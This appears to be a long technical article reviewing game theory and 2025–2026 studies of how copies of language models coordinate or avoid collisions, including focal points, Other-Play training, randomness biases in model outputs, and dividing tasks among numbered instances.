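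The rule works because each person remembers who made the call. The focal point is an assignment of one action to the caller and another to the person who answered, rather than a single action for both.

Numbered AI instances can use "the first takes the first" in the same way. Like the numbered copies in Dai's problem, they also have to choose the same rule, since "the first takes the last" would work equally well. A focal point helps them do this because "the first takes the first" is the more obvious rule.

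#### How a shared history can tell instances apart

Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, study players with the same preferences who play a coordination game repeatedly. The players don't know how their partners will choose among equally good equilibria. In some examples, once they have coordinated by chance, they use precedents as focal points. In an early round, they may even choose options that look bad, hoping to create a useful precedent.

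Precedents can help players separate as well as meet. Suppose two players face options A, B and C, and in the first round one takes A and the other B. If they want to meet, both can choose C next, because it is the only option neither has tried. If they want to stay apart, each can repeat its own choice, but this requires each player to remember which choice was its own.

In a ten-round XOR game, two instances that always choose at random succeed five times on average. If they choose at random only until they differ and then repeat their choices, they succeed about nine times. After the first success, one instance's context records that it took A and the other's that it took B. After a collision, both contexts record the same thing, so something else, such as a random draw, has to create the difference that the history then preserves.

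Goyal and Janssen examine whether perfectly rational players can be sure of learning to coordinate in this way. One difficulty is that players can continue a precedent in more than one way. After taking A and B, they would stay apart if both repeated their choices or both swapped, but they would collide if one repeated and the other swapped. They still need a rule for interpreting the past, and something has to make that rule obvious to both.

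### Other-Play: coordinating without shared labels

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied what players should do if they share no labels or history. Programmers often train cooperative agents through self-play, where each agent practises with a copy of itself. The agents can settle on an arbitrary convention that works only with partners from the same training run. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn to swerve left or right to avoid each other. When robots from separate runs meet, they crash half the time because they may have learned opposite rules.

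*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposes a training method that discourages such conventions. In its example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers, scoring 1 if they choose the same lever and 0 otherwise. If all the levers are alike, the players can only choose at random, and their average score is 0.1.

Now suppose one lever gives a reward of only 0.9 when both players choose it. If both choose at random among the nine better levers, they score 0.11 on average. If both choose the worse lever, which is the only one they can both identify without labels, they score 0.9. Agents trained with self-play usually settle on one of the better levers and score 1 with their training partner, but they fail with partners from other runs. Agents trained with Other-Play choose the 0.9 lever and score 0.9 with either kind of partner.

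The method starts with a list of symmetries, meaning ways of relabelling the options that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways of shuffling the nine better levers. During training, the agent's partner follows the same policy under a randomly chosen relabelling. If *J* is the average score and *φ* a relabelling, the goal is to choose policies *π*₁ and *π*₂ for the two players that maximize

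the average over all *φ* of *J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂)).

A convention that depends on particular labels does badly by this measure, because the partner's labels keep changing.

Other-Play can't beat 50% in the XOR game, even if the players know which of them is player 1. Suppose player 1 always takes A and player 2 always takes B. Half the relabellings swap A and B for player 2, who then takes A and collides with player 1. Every other policy also scores 50%, because the random relabelling makes the partner equally likely to take either task. Numbering the instances doesn't help if they have no common way to refer to the tasks.

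Other-Play can also leave several policies tied for best even though they don't work together. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* solves this by giving all the players the same tie-breaking function. Numbered copies similarly need the same rule for choosing between equally good maps.

Instances of one language model usually have more in common than the strangers in the lever game. They read the same task names in the same order and have learned the same associations with those names. This should make it easier for them to meet and, if they are numbered, to agree on who takes which task.

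### How well language models find focal points

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on focal points, using 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The instructions were to pick an answer, guess what a partner would pick, or coordinate with a partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

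They measured success with a coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If *m*ⱼ of *n* players choose option *j*, the index is the sum of *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) over all options, divided by *n*(*n* − 1). They then multiplied it by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. With four options, a score of 2 means two players match half the time.

When a task requires instances to differ, the unmultiplied index is the collision rate, so a higher score would be worse.

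The main comparison covered seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models matched one another more often than people did when told only to pick an answer. When the instructions mentioned a partner, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer more often depended on culture. Models from the same family matched more often than models from different families.

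When picking, the models tended to converge even without a reason to match, which is a problem for instances that need to separate. This result fits the single-round experiments by Sinishaw and colleagues, in which several models did well at matching but badly at differing.

More reasoning didn't improve matching, and sometimes reduced it. GPT-oss-120B often wrote long justifications and then chose by position, for example by taking the first option in a randomly ordered list. Two instances that do this will choose the same option if their lists are in the same order, but may choose different ones if the lists are shuffled separately.

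Aharon and colleagues tried three prompts to improve matching. Asking for the option most salient to humans had little effect, and neither did asking the model to consider features such as whether an option was unique, central or extreme. Asking for the most culturally relevant option raised the models' scores to human level or above. This prompt gave the models a common standard for choosing, which helps instances meet but gives identical instances no reason to choose differently.

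#### Dividing disks on a board

Aharon and colleagues also used a game about dividing items, the Bargaining Table, in which a blue player and an orange player have positions on a nine-by-nine board with several disks. Each player secretly assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they agree on a disk, the player they chose gets its value; otherwise, both lose 20% of its value.

Two players can divide *k* disks without a dispute in 2ᵏ ways. The one that stands out is to give each disk to the player closest to it. Both players can use this rule because each knows its own colour and can see both positions.

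GPT-oss-120B played blue against recorded choices by people who had played orange, and did about as well as a program that always followed the rule. It averaged 28.5 points and its human partners averaged 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B also averaged 28.5, but its partners averaged only 18.8. So the larger model, at least, can divide resources sensibly when the players' positions suggest who should get what. The game doesn't test identical instances, because its players always have different colours and positions.

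### A signal without an agreed meaning

A model may also believe that an option is focal when it isn't. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, study this with a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. They share all rewards and losses:

- Alice can turn on a light that Bob can see, or leave it off, at no cost.
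- She can remove the wall for a cost of 5, so that Bob sees the animal.
- She can end the game for a reward of 1.
- If Alice hasn't ended the game, Bob can stop for a reward of 0.5 or guess. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10.

If both players know that "on" means "cat", they can use the light and earn 10 every time. "On means dog" works equally well. Without an agreement, Bob learns nothing from the light, and guessing earns 0 on average. Removing the wall is then the best choice, because it always earns 10 − 5 = 5.

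Alice doesn't need complete certainty to use the light. If the players interpret it the same way with probability *p* and Bob guesses accordingly, they earn 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) on average. This is more than 5 only if *p* is above 75%.

Many models used the light anyway. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognized that neither convention was better but chose "on means cat" as the usual reading. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on means dog" was natural. Gemini 3 Pro used its convention consistently and so succeeded with copies of itself, but not with other models.

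#### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

If a model always finds the same convention natural, an instance that knows it is playing with a copy can safely use the light. Hayler and colleagues therefore told the models that their partner was an identical instance with a different role.

The models did worse with the information. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. Instead, it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light conveyed nothing. When Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think saw a dog, they went from removing the wall more than 95% of the time to about half the time. When they played Bob, they also guessed more often instead of stopping.

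The models acted as if they shared a convention with their copies, but their own behaviour was too inconsistent to provide one. Two identical instances have the same probability of choosing each convention, but they can still choose different ones. If a model says "on means cat" half the time and "on means dog" otherwise, its copies will often misunderstand each other. Alice and Bob also have different prompts, so even a deterministic model could interpret the light differently in the two roles.

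Newer models didn't reliably do better in the standard game, where the prompt doesn't mention a copy. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall when it reasoned briefly, but removed it 74% of the time when it reasoned at length. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it at most 11% of the time, far less than the older GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs for both roles. Two programs that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote separately scored −7.5 on average when paired with each other, although each scored 9.2 when it played both roles. Many of the programs relied on alphabetical order, matching "cat" with "off" or "on". But some treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which gave the opposite meaning. Alphabetical order is also a fragile convention because it can differ between languages. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

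### Shared principles against arbitrary conventions

Developers who can't agree on a convention for every game might still agree on general principles. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short set, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, and put it in every agent's prompt. Under this definition, agents should avoid signals that they could replace with an equivalent one, and players in equivalent positions should avoid relying on roles that they could swap.

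In Cat and Dog, both GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast then removed the wall every time and scored exactly 5. The principles reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2. But the effect depended on what the game required:

| Game | What the players must do | Grok 4.1 Fast failures, before and after | GPT-5.2 failures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Give a signal the same meaning, or avoid it | 53% → 0% | 9% → 0% |
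| Matrix Game | Meet on a rewarding cell of a grid | 34% → 3% | 22% → 16% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Let one player pass first | 0% → 0% | 2% → 2% |
| Brittle Bridge | Let one player cross first | 14% → 30% | 10% → 10% |

In Brittle Bridge, two players start on the same side of a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. One has to hold back while the other crosses. Who goes first is arbitrary, and the principles tell the players to avoid arbitrary choices. With these principles, some pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast instances waited for each other and never crossed. The number of failures doubled, but they were less severe, because a collapse loses 1,000 points and a standoff much less.

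Avoiding arbitrary choices makes sense for players who need to agree and have a safe alternative. Identical instances that need to separate have no safe alternative, because any division of the work between them is arbitrary. They need a principle for choosing roles, such as "the player with the lower number goes first".

The principles also discouraged players from learning a convention. In a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, players could see what the signal had meant in earlier rounds and use that in later ones. Without the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With the principles in their prompts, both revealed the answer in every round and scored 50.

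In Permuted Levers, another of the games, players must rely on history. Two players choose among five equivalent levers for ten rounds, and score 1 each time they match by choosing the same lever. Each sees the levers with differently shuffled numbers, so "lever 1" can't be a focal point. Without the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast matched in 6.1 rounds on average and GPT-5.2 in 7.2. Players who choose at random until they match and then repeat their choices would match in about 6.4.

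If one player stayed at one lever and the other tried all five in turn, they would match in eight rounds on average. So players can sometimes meet faster by acting differently, but deciding who stays and who searches is the XOR game again.

### Programs that work with strangers

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) got much better results by giving newer models up to two hours each to write and test a program for a cooperative game. Each model could test its program only against copies of that program, but was instructed to maximize the score with independently written partners. Chirra and colleagues worded the instructions differently in each run, then paired programs from separate runs.

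They compared the programs with agents trained by Other-Play and other methods. In Overcooked V2, two players cook and deliver dishes, earning 20 points for a correct dish and losing 20 for a wrong one. Yokai is a cooperative card game that tests what players remember and infer about hidden cards. The table gives average scores. Except in the column for Other-Play with its own partner, the partners come from separate runs of the same method or model:

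| Game | Other-Play, own partner | Other-Play, separate run | GPT-6 Astra, separate run | Claude Fable 5.1, separate run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2, Demo Cook Simple | 149 | 47 | 191 | 196 |
| Overcooked V2, Demo Cook Wide | 162 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Overcooked V2, Grounded Simple | 122 | 4 | 137 | 134 |
| Overcooked V2, Grounded Ring | 121 | −9 | 150 | 130 |
| Overcooked V2, Test-time Simple | 121 | −3 | 155 | 172 |
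| Overcooked V2, Test-time Wide | 175 | −11 | 177 | 218 |
| Yokai, nine cards, perfect memory | 6.6 | 4.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Yokai, nine cards, imperfect memory | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.9 |

Programs written by different models also worked well together. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens, so it probably wasn't just recalling known solutions. But in the card game Hanabi, the programs scored about 19 with partners from separate runs, while the best specialized methods scored 24.

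Better models explain part of the improvement over the results of Hayler and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra beat the best earlier method in nine of ten games even when it wrote each program in one attempt without testing it, and testing and revision usually improved the results further. It may also matter whether a model plays directly or writes a program to play. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely made the safe choice when it played Cat and Dog directly, yet its Overcooked programs scored between 129 and 202 with partners from separate runs. The games are too different for a direct comparison, but a model that handles one kind of coordination badly may do well at another.

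#### Where the roles came from

Overcooked V2 gives its players distinct roles, so most of these results don't concern identical instances. In Demo Cook Simple, the player in the left room can see the recipe, and the player in the right room has the plates and the delivery counter. A program by Claude Opus 5 used the same decision function for both players and chose each player's role based on its room. This assignment stands out, and it works because each player knows which room it is in.

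Yokai and Hanabi have symmetric roles, and one program plays both sides with separate memories. But in Hanabi, the players take turns and see different cards, so they don't face the same decision with the same information. Good scores in these games therefore don't show that identical instances can separate when they choose at the same time.

Some programs divided the work by watching their partners. In a new Overcooked kitchen called Pipeline Cook, a GPT-6 Astra program treated a partner that had recently held a plate as the likely server, regardless of its seat number. It also subtracted the ingredients its partner was carrying from the list it still had to fetch. Instances that can't see what the others are doing can't divide work this way.

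## Do copies of a language model separate when left to themselves?

In most tests, copies of a language model that should choose differently collide more often than they would by choosing evenly at random. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) give the broadest measurement in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, which covers 16 models and 301 people. They asked for one example from each of twelve categories, such as a colour, a city or a month. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for matching another participant, and others for differing. Each model answered each question 50 times under each of these instructions, with a fresh context every time. The table shows how often two answers agreed:

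| Pair | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of a model, average | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models, average | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| Two copies of Claude 4 Sonnet | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| Two copies of GPT-4o | 54% | 74% | 39% |
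| Two copies of Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |

An agreement rate of 27% is high given the number of possible answers. There are 12 months and 26 letters, and most models could list close to 100 answers in each of the other ten categories. If two instances picked at random from such lists, with every answer equally likely, they would agree on 8% of months, 4% of letters and 1% of everything else, or about 2% on average. People came close to that rate. Copies of a model agreed as often as if they were picking at random from only about four answers.

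Gemma 3 27B raises the average, which would be 23% without it, because it gave fewer than two different answers per question whatever the instructions. Models that reason before they answer did better. When differing earned the reward, all ten of them agreed at most 26% of the time, while the other six agreed at least 28% of the time. Ballestero and colleagues collected the data in November 2025, so newer reasoning models may do better. But even DeepSeek-R1, the best of the sixteen, agreed more than five times as often as would be expected by chance.

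The comparison with people is a little unfair because two people, unlike two copies, bring different tastes and memories to a question. Pairing different models closed most of the gap. Ballestero and colleagues also gave the copies varied personas based on the age, job and education of their human participants, but these copies still agreed more often than people did when the task was to differ.

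### Why copies pick the same obscure answer

The copies understood the task. When they were rewarded for differing, most of their reasoning was about finding an obscure answer. That is a sensible way to avoid matching a stranger, but it works badly with a copy because the same answers seem obscure to both. When any colour would do, the 16 models together gave "blue" 78% of the time. When copies had to differ, the models gave "teal" 26% of the time and "chartreuse" 14%. They also gave September for 30% of their months, compared with the 8% expected by chance.

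Choosing at random works better than choosing something obscure. Ballestero and colleagues had 14 of the models list 100 valid answers, or every valid answer if there were fewer, and then pick one from the list at random. Agreement between copies fell from 26% to 12%. It was 4% between a copy that had used a list and one that had simply tried to differ. So giving two copies different procedures helps more than giving both the better one, but someone then has to decide which procedure each copy uses.

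Raising the temperature to its maximum also reduced agreement, but not to the human level, and it made copies worse at matching. Telling a model that the other participant was an identical copy led it to write more about randomizing, but agreement fell by only two percentage points.

### Did two models beat the limit for identical instances?

In the single-round games of Sinishaw and colleagues, two models seem to separate almost perfectly, which identical instances can't do. Each of thirteen models played against a copy of itself, choosing among two to ten actions from a table of payoffs. Each instance gave a probability for every action, from which Sinishaw and colleagues calculated the pair's expected total payoff, *a*. They compared *a* with three benchmarks: the best possible total *O*, the worst possible total *W*, and the total *N* in the worst equilibrium where both players use the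 same strategy. The score is

(*a* − *N*)/(*O* − *N*) if *a* is at least *N*, and (*a* − *N*)/(*N* − *W*) if it is lower.

A score of 1 is the best possible outcome, 0 equals the equilibrium, and −1 is the worst possible outcome.

The open-weight model Gemma 3 12B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in two games where both players do best by cooperating, but below −0.5 in games that reward choosing different actions. With two actions, −0.5 means the copies choose differently only a quarter of the time. Larger open-weight models were not consistently better than smaller ones. In games with two teams of interchangeable instances and three actions, most of them scored below the equilibrium.

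Only GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both from mid-2026, did well at differing. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that reward it.

To see whether identical instances could manage this, suppose that differing pays 1 and matching pays 0. Identical instances that choose among *k* actions differ at most 1 − 1/*k* of the time. If each instance names a single action with certainty, the round scores 1 when the actions differ and −1 when they match, so the average score is at most (1 − 1/*k*) − 1/*k*, or 1 − 2/*k*. Spreading probability over several actions can't raise this maximum. It is 0 with two actions but 0.8 with ten, where even random choices rarely match. A positive score in the larger games is therefore weak evidence of coordination. Averaged over games with two to ten actions, the maximum is 0.57, well below GPT-5.6 Luna's score.

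Gemini 3.5 Flash also exceeded the ceiling, averaging 0.89 over the seven kinds of two-action game. A score of 0 in the game that rewards differing and a perfect 1 in the other six would average 0.86.

Something must therefore have distinguished the two instances. Sinishaw and colleagues write that they queried the instances "as Players 1 and 2", but also that the instances had no player index to break the tie. The paper doesn't include the prompts. The payoffs suggest that the instances did know their positions. Each instance was told to maximize its own reward, and in some games the two players get different rewards from the same outcome, so an instance could follow the instruction only if it knew which rewards were its own. It could then use a rule such as "player 1 takes the first action".

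If so, the scores are good evidence that stronger models can use player numbers to divide up roles. Several small models apparently had the same information and still collided. But the scores are not evidence that identical instances can beat the symmetric limit.

### What instances do with a shared history

When identical instances play a game repeatedly, each can base its choices on its own record once their random draws differ. But a record of what the whole group did can lead every instance to make the same choice.

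#### The minority game

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) studied this in *Crowded at the Frontier* with eleven players who choose side A or side B in every round. Players on the less crowded side gain a point and the others lose one. Each instance saw the last three winning sides, its own choices and payoffs in those rounds, and its total score. Some instances ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest ran the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table gives average points per round, with Pro's advantage calculated before rounding:

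| Pro instances out of 11 | Pro | Flash-Lite | Pro's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | −0.26 | |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | +0.11 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.04 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.33 |
| 11 | −0.40 | | |

The averages are negative because the losing side is always larger. The best possible average is −0.09, which occurs when five players win and six lose. Eleven players tossing coins would average −0.25. Eleven Flash-Lite instances did about as well as players tossing coins, while eleven Pro instances did much worse.

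Chong and colleagues explain the reversal with a simple model. After any given history, a Flash-Lite instance takes the side its group leans towards with probability 1/2 + *ε*, and a Pro instance takes the opposite side with probability *q*. If a fraction *f* of the players run Pro, the two groups' pulls balance when

2*ε*(1 − *f*) = (2*q* − 1)*f*.

Below this share, Pro wins because its preferred side is usually the less crowded one. Above it, the Pro instances crowd that side themselves. With the estimates *ε* = 0.039 and *q* = 0.737, this share works out to 14% of the players. Pro's measured advantage disappeared at about 13%, or between one and two Pro instances out of eleven.

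The close agreement is partly luck. The uncertainty in the estimates allows a prediction anywhere from 7% to 25%, and Chong and colleagues ran each combination only one to three times. Pro also may not have been responding to the Flash-Lite crowd at all, because any habit that the Pro instances share would cause the loss at six. Six players who lean the same way tend to form the majority whichever side they choose. If the six had split up as well as possible, the model predicts they would have kept an advantage of 0.36.

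#### The crowded bar

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) uses a version of the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant only when it isn't too crowded. In each round, four instances each decide whether to request one unit of a resource that has two units available. Requests exceeded supply in 72.5% of rounds with larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 53.8% with smaller ones. If each instance had decided by tossing a coin, requests would have exceeded supply in about 31% of rounds.

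The coin-toss figure is a harsh standard, because the scoring encouraged requests. An instance lost a point whenever it stayed out and the others didn't exceed the supply, even if its own request would have caused an overload. In the only equilibrium where all four instances follow the same strategy, each requests a unit about 65% of the time, and together they exceed the supply in 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to that overload rate, while the larger ones did clearly worse.

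Mori and Johnson caution that the runs differed in more than model size. Many prompts also described a personality, which had a large effect. When three instances competed for one unit, the share of rounds with an overload ranged from 25% when every prompt described a cautious character to 89% when every prompt described an optimist.

Seeing more of what the others did can make crowding worse. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten instances of a small Qwen model play an El Farol game for 20 rounds without exchanging messages. Every instance saw its own history and a summary of the previous round. Some also saw the past actions of particular other instances, and the group tended to do worse when there were more of these links. Instances tended to avoid what they had seen others do, so those that saw the same crowd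 moved away from it together. By contrast, seeing how many agents chose each location speeds up separation under the rule that Alpern and Reyniers studied, because an agent that is alone stays where it is.

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) report a milder result in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*. With twenty GPT-4o agents, attendance at the bar settled slightly above the crowding threshold of twelve. But these agents could talk to their neighbours and had different names and starting positions, so they had several differences they could use to separate.

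#### Escaping a loop

Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) designed *LoopBench* to test whether agents can stop making the same choices at the same time. The agents are arranged in a ring of 3, 5 or 11, and each tries to choose a different colour from its two neighbours. There are only two colours and the number of agents is odd, so at least one neighbouring pair must match. If all the agents start with the same colour and each switches to avoid its neighbours, they all switch together and the conflict never ends.

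The table shows how close each method came to the fewest possible conflicts, averaged over 15 steps. A method that never improves on the starting position scores 0%.

| Method | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.5% | 57.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.2% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Random baseline | 68.8% | 54.4% | 50.0% |
| Update with probability 0.3 | 75.0% | 80.0% | 83.2% |

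OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did far better than the small GPT-4.1 nano, but a simple rule that updates an agent's colour with probability 0.3 beat o3 in every ring. o3 clearly beat the random baseline only in the largest ring. However, it was the most stable method and hardly ever made moves that added conflicts.

The agents' private notes show how o3 got out of conflicts. It first switched to whatever colour its neighbours weren't using, and later made it a rule to wait a turn to see whether they would resolve the conflict. Waiting can't separate agents that all wait for the same number of turns, so some other difference between the agents must have contributed.

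The node numbers are one possible explanation. Every prompt included the agent's own number and those of its neighbours, so the agents were never identical. In a few extra runs, GPT-5.1 explicitly used the numbers, proposing that the agent with the smallest number switch while the others stay. LoopBench therefore can't show what o3 would do without labels.

### How random are a model's random choices?

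The limits for random choice assume that instances draw independently and spread their choices evenly. Uneven choices are the more common problem. Sampling normally makes the draws independent unless the instances share a seed. The SGLang system, for example, accepts a seed with each request and can then repeat its output even above temperature zero, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

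#### The collision rate

As in the customer-support example, the collision rate for two independent instances is the sum of the squared probabilities of the options, *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …. With *K* options, the rate is lowest, at 1/*K*, when all are equally likely. One very likely option makes the rate high, because a probability of 0.8 contributes 0.64 on its own. Dividing 1 by the collision rate gives the number of equally likely options that would produce the same rate. With *n* instances, the average number of colliding pairs is the collision rate times *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

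Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) provide figures for this formula in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked GPT-4o for several kinds of uniformly random choice, 200 times each at temperature 1. The share of the favourite answer sets a minimum for the collision rate, which the other answers can only raise:

| Request | Favourite answer | Its share | Minimum collision rate | Rate if choices were even |
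|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 61% | 1% |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 94% | 10% |
| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | 23% | 4% |
| Coin toss | Heads | 85% | 74% | 50% |

Two copies of GPT-4o, each choosing from 100 numbers, would pick the same number more often than two fair coins would land on the same side. They would still often match if the model's favourite, 42, were ruled out. When Jang and colleagues told the model not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls.

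#### Where the favourites come from

The same problem appears in many models besides GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the probability of each number directly from the outputs of 18 families of open-weight models, so the figures contain no sampling error. Tuning models to follow instructions made the choice less even in all 15 families where Ansari could compare the tuned version with the base model, which is trained only to continue text.

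Making every number from 1 to 30 equally likely would require moving 13.5% of the base version of Gemma 3 4B's probability to other numbers. The tuned version would require moving 96.6%, because it puts almost all its probability on 17. Jang and colleagues found that each further stage of tuning made another model, OLMo 2, worse at random choice, while extra training on text without instructions did not make a Qwen model worse.

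Tuned models also almost never choose the first or last number in the range and mostly avoid multiples of ten. If instances pick tasks by number from a list of 30, they could leave tasks 1, 10, 20 and 30 undone no matter how many instances there are.

Results for somewhat newer models are mixed. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) rates randomness on a scale where 0 means one repeated answer and values near 1 mean an almost even spread. When picking whole numbers from −10 to 10, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast scored between 0.57 and 0.87. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.73 when asked in English and 0 when asked in Chinese, so a model that randomizes well with one prompt may fail with another. These figures may not hold for the newest systems, because all these models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which wrote successful coordination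 programs for Chirra and colleagues.

#### Longer answers

Longer answers allow more variety, but models still repeat them. *Vibe Password Generation*, by the security company Irregular, found that GPT, Claude and Gemini all produced weak passwords. Schneier's *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* quotes the figures for Claude. Fifty requests produced only 30 different passwords, one of which appeared 18 times. Two of those 50 answers picked at random match about 13% of the time.

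*Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) found that models also repeated whole lottery tickets, even though there are almost 14 million ways to choose six numbers from 49. Two systems had the same most common ticket.

Given these results, instances that try to separate by inventing names for themselves or their files may choose the same ones. A string that a model writes may look random and still match one written by a copy, while a random string from the operating system would almost never repeat.

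#### What temperature can and can't fix

Raising the temperature does little to vary a model's choices when it very strongly favours one token. If the scores of the top two tokens differ by *g*, the first is exp(*g*/*T*) times as likely as the second at temperature *T*. Jang and colleagues found gaps of more than 14 for some requests for random choices. With a gap of 14, the first token is more than a million times as likely as the second at a temperature of 1, and still about 1,100 times as likely at 2, the highest setting in GPT-4o's interface. A 70–30 split would require a temperature near 17.

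At temperature zero, only numerical noise can separate copies. Thinking Machines found that this noise can change the wording of an answer while leaving its content almost unchanged. Even different hardware seems to do little to separate copies. In Ansari's data, two machines with different processors and number formats ran the same models, always taking the most likely token, and gave the same number in 93.6% of 125 comparisons.

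#### Supplying a random number

Since models are poor at producing random numbers, a developer might put one in each prompt. Chong and colleagues tried this in the minority game by giving each instance a private random number between 0 and 1 every round, which it could use or ignore. The simplest rule is to play A if the number is below one half and B otherwise. Pro's choices matched this rule in 58% of calls, compared with 50% expected by chance. That is the rate we would expect if Pro followed the rule in about one sixth of calls and matched it by chance in half of the rest. Flash-Lite mentioned the number in 88% of its explanations but matched the rule in 52% of calls.

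The numbers made the choices of two or six Pro instances much less correlated, but hardly changed the correlation among three. Pro still didn't regain its advantage, and a single Pro instance lost the advantage it had.

Using the number more often would help only if the instances knew how many copies of their own model were playing. In Chong and colleagues' model, six Pro instances would have to replace about 86% of their choices with coin tosses to avoid losing to Flash-Lite, while a single Pro instance does best by never tossing a coin. The instances didn't know which models the others were running, so they couldn't work out how often to use the number.

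A developer can instead use ordinary software to add randomness after the model has answered. In some runs, Mori and Johnson's program reversed an instance's decision with probability 0.15, which kept the final actions more varied than temperature sampling alone did. If two instances would otherwise always choose the same action, this makes them differ 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 26%, of the time. Reversing each decision with probability 0.5 would raise this to 50%, but the model's own choice would then have no influence on the final action.

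The model can still influence which task is picked by setting the probabilities for a random draw. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could state the probabilities of a requested distribution almost perfectly but couldn't draw from it. On average, correcting its stated probabilities would have meant moving only 3% of their total, compared with at least 43% for its own draws under each of eight prompts. Each instance could list the tasks with a probability for each, and a program with its own random source could pick one. If the model gave *K* tasks equal probabilities, two instances would pick the same task 1/*K* of the time.

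## When does an instance number or role label divide the work?

A number that differs between instances can divide the work perfectly, as long as a rule links the number to the tasks. One common rule uses remainders. Suppose *n* instances have the numbers 0 to *n* − 1. Instance *i* takes every task whose position in a list leaves remainder *i* when divided by *n*. Four instances would divide ten tasks like this:

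| Instance | Tasks it takes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 8 |
| 1 | 1, 5, 9 |
| 2 | 2, 6, 10 |
| 3 | 3, 7 |

Dividing a task's position by the number of instances leaves exactly one remainder, so each task has exactly one owner, and the instances' shares differ by at most one task. The instances don't need to exchange messages or rely on chance. As in UDT1.1, each instance chooses an assignment of all the tasks, then does its own part.

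### What the instances have to agree on

The rule works only if all the instances have the same count, the same list in the same order, and the same understanding of the rule. Small mistakes about any of these leave some tasks undone and others done twice:

- If instance 3 thinks there are five instances, it takes tasks 3 and 8. Instance 0 also takes task 8, and nobody takes task 7.
- If instance 1 starts counting at zero, it takes the second, sixth and tenth tasks, which belong to instance 2. Nobody takes the first, fifth and ninth.
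- If two instances divide ten tasks and one has the list in reverse, both take the same five tasks. (With nine tasks, they would happen not to collide.)

If each of the four instances had the ten tasks in its own random order, together they would cover 6.9 of the tasks on average. Ten independent random picks would cover 6.5, so the instance numbers would hardly help.

Sorting the tasks by name gives every instance the same order, but an entry missing from one instance's list still shifts every later position in that list. Engineers can avoid this with a hash function, which turns a name into a number that looks random but is the same for every instance. Each instance then divides the hash of a task's name, instead of the task's position, by *n*. A missing entry then affects only that task. Hashing makes the shares less even, though. With ten tasks, there is a 22% chance that at least one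 of the four instances gets nothing.

### When instances crash or join

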